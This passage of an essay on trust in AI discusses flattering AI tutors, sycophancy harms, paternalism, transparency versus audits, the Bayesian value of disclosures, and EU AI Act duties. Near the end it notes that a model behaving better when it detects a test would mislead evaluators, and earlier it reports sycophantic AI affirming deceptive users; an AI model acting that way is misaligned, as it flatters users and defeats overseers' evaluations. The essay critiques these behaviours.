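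Baier includes the words "worthwhile activity" because she doesn't think betraying trust is always wrong. In her Tanner Lectures she gives the example of a producer of poisons, whose work goes better when those involved trust one another, but decent people would want to destroy that trust.

Good intentions are not enough to justify raising trust or engagement at the expense of accuracy. Baier imagines a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, thinking it will look better. Even if the babysitter means well, the parents never handed over that decision. A developer makes a similar mistake if it inflates an AI system's praise because it believes students need confidence, when the students asked for help with their essays.

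The argument also assumes that the student accepted the risk. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) observes that many people who use AI systems have little choice, voice or recourse. If a school makes the tutor compulsory, the student is vulnerable to the company whether or not she trusts it. The company then has at least as much reason to be honest, but because of its power over her rather than her trust.

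### Baier's test

Baier also proposes a way to tell decent trust from corrupt trust. She imagines a husband who trusts his wife with the care of their children. If he relies on her fear of his revenge, or she relies on his failure to notice what she does behind his back, finding this out would tend to destroy the relationship. If each relies on the other's love or on a shared concern for the children, finding out would probably strengthen it. Trust is therefore morally bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew they were being relied on.

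One can apply the test to an AI product by asking what the developer is counting on in its users, and whether those users would still trust the product if they knew what it was.

Flattery normally fails this test. The student would stop believing the praise if she knew that the company praises nearly everyone, and the company counts on her not knowing. Smith and colleagues came close to running the test when they flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw the flags had much less trust in the chatbot's good intentions.

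Some flattery may pass Baier's test, however, because people may enjoy compliments they know to be insincere and trust the flatterer anyway. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites a marketing study by Chan and Sengupta titled "Insincere Flattery Actually Works". Baier's test assumes that people have enough self-respect to resent being used, and she admits that without that self-respect "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" might pass.

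One test of a design choice is whether it would still work if the developer told users the reason for it. A polished interface passes if the developer expects people to use the product more because the buttons are easy to find, but not if the developer is relying on users to mistake good looks for accuracy.

A developer can fairly raise trust by publishing an error rate that is true and relevant. It is counting on users to understand evidence, and they can still do that after learning that the developer is counting on it. But if the developer ran ten tests and published only the most flattering result, it is counting on users not knowing about the other nine.

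The company behind the friendly tutor could say openly, "We made the tutor friendly because students practise more when they feel encouraged." Most students would probably keep using it, much as they keep working with human teachers whose encouragement is plainly part of the job. The tutor fails the test if the company is also counting on students to check its answers less carefully because it seems like a friend, or to feel guilty about cancelling.

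A design can pass Baier's test and still be wrong. Baier worries that the test looks at two parties at a time and ignores the wider network of people around them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to take his side in every quarrel with his wife, and the company openly agrees. The man and the company have nothing to hide from each other, but the wife may suffer. Baier also warns that checking can damage healthy trust, as digging up a plant to inspect its roots can kill it. A fall in trust after a disclosure therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that something was wrong.

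### Whether users end up worse off

1. The flattering version leaves students worse off than the honest one would.
2. The company could offer the honest version at a reasonable cost.
3. It is wrong to leave people worse off for your own gain when you could avoid it at a reasonable cost.
4. So the company should offer the honest version.

Whether flattery leaves people worse off is an empirical question. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported cases of medical and financial harm, emotional dependence and worsening mental illness. *Position* (2026) describes conversations in which users became frightened or unsure of what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the exchanges said that users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for a delusion. These reports show that serious harm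 can happen, but not how often it does.

Subtler harms may be more common. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and found the effect described in its title. This is a fairer comparison than one between an AI that flatters users and one that condemns them. Users can be harmed in this way without believing a false claim.

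Adding up benefits and harms can still favour flattery. Suppose 1,000 people each get a small pleasure worth 1 point from a flattering chatbot, and five of them also suffer a harm worth 100 points. The gains total 1,000 points and the losses 500, so someone who cares only about the sum should approve. But the five have a strong complaint, especially if nobody told them about the risk. The premise about leaving people worse off holds only for those five.

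Harm also can't be the only objection to raising trust or engagement at the expense of accuracy. Someone who manipulates a friend into a good decision does the friend no harm, yet most people think the manipulation is at least somewhat objectionable. The welfare argument is best at ranking wrongs by seriousness. For example, it explains why lying to someone about a lump in their body is worse than lying to a hobbyist about their poem.

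### The case for comfort

Some people prefer comfort to correction, and they may have good reasons. Someone who shows a chatbot a poem about their late father may not want criticism of its metre. In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that humans flatter one another too, and warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the perceived empathy and usability that lead people to adopt AI. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which proposes a way to measure excessive praise, concedes that what counts as excessive is a value judgement and may vary between cultures, settings and users.

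A developer that insists on correcting people may therefore be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides their choices for their own good. It would be putting its own view of a good life, in which accuracy matters more than consolation, ahead of theirs.

Encouragement can also do good, sometimes without being inaccurate. Suppose a student has a 45% chance of passing an exam, but hearing her tutor say "you'll probably pass" makes her work harder and raises her chance to 60%. The tutor is then right. The researchers who told people that a chatbot was caring hoped for a similar benefit in therapy. If the student's chance rises only to 48%, the encouragement has helped her but is still false. In that case, the tutor could have said that her chances were nearly even and that practice would improve them, which might have worked just as well.

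The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to distinguish what a user knowingly chooses from what a developer infers from clicks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, makes this distinction in its instructions for detecting flattery, which exempt praise the user explicitly asked for, for instance by saying "be my hype person". The student with the flattering tutor came back to it, but she never asked for praise.

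A user's return to a system is weak evidence that it gives them what they want. Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examines what happens when platforms optimise for engagement and people's preferences are inconsistent. Someone can finish a bowl of crisps while wishing they would stop, and a host who counted the crisps would wrongly conclude that they wanted more. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment* (2025) states that relying on engagement serves users only if the time they spend is in proportion to what they get out of it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and argue that satisfying preferences does not give recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, a coherent moral justification.

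So the company could make honest feedback the default and offer a setting called "encouraging", with a note that it may leave out weaknesses. This wouldn't override anyone's preference, because students who want comfort could still choose that setting.

But a user's consent doesn't always justify giving up accuracy. Users who ask to hear no criticism of their poems know roughly what they are giving up, but they can't knowingly agree to leave a medical error uncorrected if they haven't noticed it, because explaining the choice would reveal the error. A person who is losing touch with reality may ask an assistant to agree with everything, and a developer should not treat that request like a request for a cheerful tone.

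Users' choices can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that fits its user closely earns trust and is used more. Its influence then grows, which holds the user to preferences it learned in the past. Flattery makes this worse by hiding signs that the assistant no longer fits the user. Asking users from time to time whether they still want the setting would help a little.

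Finally, users who choose comfort over accuracy can waive only their own interests, not those of the people their actions affect, who made no such choice. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law.

### When a designer may set out to raise trust

Trying to make people trust a system more is compatible with all of these arguments. A designer may do so if the system is better for those people than the alternative they actually have, and if the designer persuades them with true and representative evidence. The case is stronger when distrust does serious harm, and stronger still when that harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged.

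If an AI assistant raised the share of eligible people who fill in a welfare benefits form correctly from 60% to 80%, about 60 of every 300 people who refused to use it would miss out on money they would have received with its help. Manzini and colleagues and *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of public attitudes, both warn that too little trust can make people miss opportunities like this.

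The 300 may have reasons for their distrust, though. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports interviews in which one person feared that AI would be more likely to deny people benefits, while others thought that its apparent neutrality might ease worries about human bias. Baier writes that women, proletarians and ex-slaves "cannot ignore the virtues of watchful distrust". Before trying to change the minds of people who distrust the assistant, the agency should find out whether it works as well for them as it does on average. If it doesn't, their distrust is warranted and the agency should fix the assistant.

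If it does, the agency can publish error rates for each group and let people see how earlier applications turned out. This may not be enough. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to use a superior model after seeing its results. Giving the assistant a warm voice and a reassuring name could get more people their money. The voice is acceptable if it makes the assistant less intimidating, so that people try it and look at the evidence. But it is a poor substitute for evidence, because people who trust the assistant for its voice will go on trusting it after a bad update.

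### Objections to calibrated trust itself

Even trust that perfectly matches a system's reliability may be undesirable. Everett and colleagues imagine an AI that teaches and grades as well as human teachers do, and argue that this alone wouldn't mean schools should replace their teachers with it. They cite worries that society could lose ethical skill, and that it could become an "algocracy", in which algorithms structure public life and limit how far people can take part in it. A respondent to a survey on legal AI, reported in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), expressed a related worry: "We are increasingly losing the ability to trust our own intuition."

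A series of sensible decisions can weaken people's ability to notice an AI's errors. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 85% of cases correctly and an AI diagnoses 95%. If the doctor can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, following it every time is best for today's patients. After some years without practice, the doctor's own accuracy falls to 70%. The doctor's trust was calibrated throughout, but if a new disease starts to mislead the AI, the doctor is now less likely to notice. To keep their trust calibrated in the future, doctors may therefore need to rely on the AI somewhat less than would be best today.

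The reply is that this is an objection to handing work over, which trust doesn't oblige anyone to do. A parent can believe, correctly, that an AI grades essays as well as a teacher and still want a teacher to read their child's work. Benk and Sokol similarly treat following an AI's advice as delegation, which is only one way of dealing with a hard decision. People can also adopt a rule or proceed in small steps. Calibration helps to show whether an AI is good enough for a job, but people still have to decide whether to hand it over. Some skills also aren't worth preserving, and few people regret that they can't calculate square roots by hand. Nor does an AI tutor displace anyone in a village that has no teacher.

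This reply works better for individuals than for institutions. The parent can choose a human teacher only while schools still employ some. If most families find the AI good enough and schools stop hiring people to teach, the remaining families lose the option, even if everyone's trust is well calibrated. Schools and the public should therefore decide together whether to keep human teachers.

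## Should trust be earned through transparency or through outside checks?

A government agency that wants people to trust its AI assistant for benefits forms could publish the assistant's record and let people weigh the evidence themselves. It could instead ask an outside body to test the assistant and announce a verdict, but then people would have to trust that body.

There is a good case for publishing the assistant's record. Suppose it shows that the assistant fills in 95% of forms correctly for pensioners but only 70% for self-employed people. Pensioners then have reason to rely on it, and self-employed claimants to check its work. Most claimants will never read the record, but a journalist or a charity may notice the 70% and press the agency to fix it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recounts in *Transparency is Surveillance* that Jeremy Bentham defended open government for a similar reason.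 Bentham thought power would corrupt officials unless the public watched them. Publishing also respects people's judgement by letting them decide whether to rely on the assistant.

### Secrecy and deception

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that openness produces trust. She observed that British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever, while reported trust in them seemed to fall. This is weak evidence that openness does harm, since the two trends may have had different causes. O'Neill also distrusts the polls, because people who tell pollsters they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations.

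Her better argument is that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Family members can trust one another without disclosing their finances or love lives. A stranger who gives wrong directions by mistake is irritating, but one who does it on purpose treats the person asking as a dupe. Publishing more information does not stop deception and can encourage it. For example, a head teacher who knows that a pupil's reference will become public may write something bland and evasive.

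Experts may also leave out doubts for what they see as the public's own good. Moore (2018) quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists disagree among themselves about globalisation but keep their caveats out of public debate, for fear of giving arguments to people who don't understand the gains from trade. Moore points out that this strategy can't work if the speaker admits to it. An AI developer could likewise omit a real weakness from a safety report because it thinks the product is good and the public would overreact. The report would mislead readers even though it disclosed many other things.

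O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. They may not be able to do this with a 200-page safety report, but they can with the claim that an assistant filled in 950 of 1,000 forms correctly, if they can get the forms and count the correct ones.

Her alternative to total openness is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to assess them. She contrasts this with ranking institutions by simple targets, which can lead a school to choose an easier exam board to make its results look better. Similarly, a developer whose reputation depends on one published test has a reason to train its model for that test.

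### Explaining expert work to the public

O'Neill worries that experts will invent reasons that the public can understand. Nguyen credits her with this point and adds a worse possibility, which is that experts will change what they do. Expert reasons are often hard for outsiders to assess. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill, from its colour, movement and eye contact, without being able to set out the reasoning. Nguyen describes three ways in which a demand for public reasons can affect such a person:

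- **Deception.** The doctor acts on instinct and then writes down a reason that fits the official criteria.
- **Limitation.** The doctor does only what the official criteria can justify, but still uses expert judgement to choose among those options.
- **Guidance.** The doctor starts to treat the official criteria as the goal.

Nguyen's examples come mostly from public bodies and charities. The rating service Charity Navigator long scored charities by how little they spent on running costs, and some charities cut so many staff that they became less effective. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

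An AI developer faces similar pressure if customers insist on reasons they can follow. Suppose an opaque program diagnoses 95% of cases correctly and a simpler one, whose reasoning any patient can read, diagnoses 90%. The simpler program would make 50 more errors in every 1,000 cases. Readable programs are sometimes just as accurate, but a rule that always required readable reasoning would exclude the opaque program even when it made fewer errors.

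The debate is about who should inspect the work as well as how much they should see. Nguyen distinguishes opening work to other experts from opening it to the public, and finds public oversight more intrusive because the public lacks expertise and time. But expert oversight won't satisfy someone who suspects the whole profession. A legislator who thinks philosophy is worthless will not care that one philosophy department approves of another, and a critic of the AI industry may likewise dismiss approval from evaluators who used to work in it.

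Nguyen also accepts that close surveillance is most justified when the people under it are likely to be corrupt or biased. A company that earns more when its assistant recommends a particular hotel is more likely to be biased or corrupt than a paediatrician is. The objection is therefore weaker against requiring a developer to disclose its commissions, which anyone can understand, than against requiring a medical program to justify every diagnosis in lay terms.

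### Trust as checking less

Ferrario and Loi (2022) reach a different objection in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* by treating trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On this account, an explanation supports a user's trust only if it gives the user a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the user to check the system less.

Some critics doubt that explanations justify trust in a program. Tests show how reliable a program is, and an explanation adds nothing to the result. A program with clear explanations but a short test record does not deserve more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Explanations are useful for examining a suspicious answer, but Ferrario and Loi would say that a doctor who uses them for this is trusting the program less, because examining answers is a form of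 monitoring.

In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a patient has skin cancer. The AI is more accurate than the dermatologist on average, so overruling it would seem unwise. But a map of the pixels that most influenced the AI shows they are far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the AI has probably made a mistake and ignores its diagnosis.

The explanation has not made the AI more reliable, but it may have made the dermatologist and the AI more reliable as a pair. If so, the patient has a better reason for trusting the pair. This resolves the apparent paradox that people can trust medical AI only if they trust some doctors not to trust the AI fully. Ferrario and Loi reason from definitions and call for experiments to test their account. Clinicians do not always catch errors as this dermatologist did. In the study of 457 clinicians described earlier,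 explanations did not reveal an AI's bias.

How much people check also depends on the stakes, as with the traveller's train times and restaurant hours, so people may check less without trusting more.

### Why verify, if proof makes trust unnecessary?

O'Neill says, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Manzini and colleagues also say that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. If so, earning trust through evidence seems self-defeating, because complete evidence would remove the need for trust.

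Evidence is rarely complete. Suppose a user checks 100 of an assistant's answers, picked at random, and finds no errors. The user can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, because an assistant with an error rate of 3% or more would have less than a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly. Accepting the next answer unchecked still takes some trust, but the checks give the user good reason for it. They are much weaker evidence about the next version of the assistant.

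Outside checks require users to trust the checker. O'Neill observes that auditors scrutinise accounts and examiners mark exams, and asks whether they are trustworthy. Adding an auditor of auditors raises the same question about the new auditor. Outside checks can still help, because an auditor may have less reason to lie than the company, and a user can learn about one auditor more easily than about 50 products.

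Users also lose nothing when they have less need for trust. Manzini and colleagues describe philosophers who distinguish trust from confidence, which rests on outside rules and safeguards. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's motives can still have confidence in a hospital because of its professional standards, certificates and legal duties. On this view, people should ask for guarantees instead of trying to trust someone whose interests may conflict with theirs. A booking assistant that takes no commissions gives its users less to worry about than one that takes commissions but promises they won't affect its recommendations.

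### When a disclosure is evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a disclosure should change someone's mind about a developer. After the disclosure, the odds that the developer is trustworthy equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely a trustworthy developer is to make that disclosure than an untrustworthy one.

Suppose half of all developers are trustworthy. Nearly all of the trustworthy ones say they take safety seriously, but so do most of the untrustworthy ones. The table compares this statement with one that untrustworthy developers can rarely make, such as a truthful report that they passed a hard outside test.

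| | "We take safety seriously" | "We passed a hard outside test" |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy developers who can say it | 90% | 90% |
| Untrustworthy developers who can say it | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that a developer who says it is trustworthy | 53% | 90% |
| Chance that a developer who doesn't say it is trustworthy | 33% | 10% |

The first, easy statement multiplies the odds by only 1.125 (90/80), while the second multiplies them by 9. People learn more from the absence of the easy statement than from its presence, because a developer who makes it gains 3 percentage points and one who doesn't loses 17. Developers therefore have good reason to make it, even though it is only weak evidence in their favor.

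A dishonest developer willing to publish one easy, reassuring statement will probably publish ten, so the other nine may add almost nothing. Ten statements like the first would raise the chance to 76% if they were independent.

Even good evidence can leave doubt if trustworthy developers are rare. If only one developer in ten is trustworthy, passing the hard test raises the chance that a developer is trustworthy from 10% to 50%.

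The most valuable disclosures are the ones that cost an untrustworthy developer much more than a trustworthy one. Expense alone is not enough, since an advertising campaign costs both about the same. A claim is harder to fake if the developer would be fined for a false one, or if outsiders can check it against records the developer doesn't control.

The checker's independence matters for the same reason. Suppose that 30% of outside tests pass everyone, and users can't tell which ones. The share of trustworthy developers who pass rises to 93%, but the share of untrustworthy ones who pass rises from 10% to 37%. A pass then raises the chance that a developer is trustworthy from 50% to only 72%.

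### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues want evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and the work of outside bodies. For the holiday assistant that might favour hotels that pay commission, the evidence could look like this.

At the design level, the developer would test whether a payment changes the ranking of otherwise identical hotels. It would also study how people use the assistant. Manzini and colleagues note that most safety tests examine what a system can do and neglect harms that arise when people interact with it. A tester could confirm that every price is accurate but miss that users believe the assistant is acting in their interest.

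At the level of the organisation, the developer could publish principles, set up an internal review body, and assign a team that didn't build the assistant to test it and monitor it after release. Drawing on earlier work, Manzini and colleagues favour "verifiable claims", which are precise enough to be proved false. "No payment from a hotel affects its ranking" is such a claim, while "We put travellers first" is too vague.

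Outside bodies, such as regulators, auditors and standards organisations, would check that the company's own monitoring is sound and give users a way to seek redress. An auditor could compare the company's income from hotels with the assistant's recommendations.

Each level has gaps that the others can help cover. Design tests can miss behaviour that appears only after release, for instance when two people's assistants compete for the same concert tickets. A company's own reviewers work for an employer that has commercial goals and may have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details secret. Outside bodies can struggle to find out who is responsible when one company trains the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant. For example, a company that offers a booking assistant may not know why the model favours large hotel chains.

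A developer can also adopt the language of these safeguards without changing what it does, which critics call ethics-washing. Metzinger made this charge against the European guidelines he had helped to write. In a footnote, Manzini and colleagues cite the observation that companies often face few concrete consequences for breaking such commitments, but can improve their reputations immediately by signing up to them. A "trustworthy AI" label without tests or penalties belongs in the first column of the table above.

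Some published commitments are still useful despite this criticism. Outsiders can show that a company has broken a precise promise, and a regulator may be able to punish the company for a false one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for AI systems according to their risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law aims to foster trustworthy AI, and also mentions increasing AI adoption. These aims can conflict when people are right to distrust a product. Three of the Act's articles deal most directly with transparency and checking.

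Article 13 covers high-risk systems, including programs that score exams, sort job applications or decide who gets credit. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires developers to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The developer of a credit-scoring program therefore owes these instructions to the bank, not to the loan applicant. This fits Nguyen's preference for informed overseers, though a bank may care more about its losses than about errors that hurt applicants.

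The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it runs. Developers must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

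Knowing about automation bias doesn't tell someone which answers are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on the providers of AI systems neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A loan officer with two minutes for each file may know about over-reliance and still not have time to avoid it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers many ordinary chatbots and image generators. According to the European Commission's list of its main duties, developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

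These notices help people who would otherwise mistake a machine for a person or a fake video for a real one. They do little for a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine but doesn't know what it has been instructed to do. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but labeling it as AI did not.

Only part of this law applies so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

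| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act, including Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

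In early December 2026, Article 50 is in force but Articles 13 and 14 are not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies. A fine like this makes a false disclosure more expensive only if someone is likely to detect it.

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment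 only bought time. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable could make the same complaint, since people seeking loans or jobs must wait longer for the protection.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can verify

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should not flatter users or always agree with them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out even white lies and says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is engaging.

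A developer can easily write a document describing how its model is meant to behave, so the document is weak evidence that the model will behave that way. It is more useful as a standard that outsiders can test the model against. Naveed and Fain, for example, found without OpenAI's help that GPT-5.4-mini fell short of OpenAI's stated aim.

Outsiders can test some promises about honesty, sycophancy and engagement by using the product, but they need the developer's cooperation to find out what the developer rewards.

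| Promise | What an outsider can test alone | What requires the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not flatter users | Submit the same essay as one's own and as a stranger's, and compare the feedback | Whether training rewards users' approval |
| Payments do not affect its advice | Compare its advice on companies known to pay and on similar ones that don't | The payments themselves, and whether revenue affects training |
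| It does not try to prolong conversations | Say goodbye many times and count the replies that try to keep the user talking | Whether the company rewards staff or models for longer sessions |

Tests of behaviour can justify what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, provided an untrustworthy system could not pass them. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests they should have failed, because their software detected a test and reduced pollution while it lasted. An AI model that behaved better when it detected a test would mislead evaluators in the same way, so they need tests that look like ordinary use and records of how the model behaves with real users.

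Transparency and outside checks are therefore less like alternatives than the agency's choice suggests. Evaluators need far more information from a developer than the public does, including training records and payment data that most users could not interpret. Users need a few specific claims that they or someone they trust can check, and enough information about the evaluator to judge its verdict, including who pays it, which version of the product it tested and how often it rejects products. If an evaluator would pass every product, its approval gives users no evidence that a product is trustworthy.
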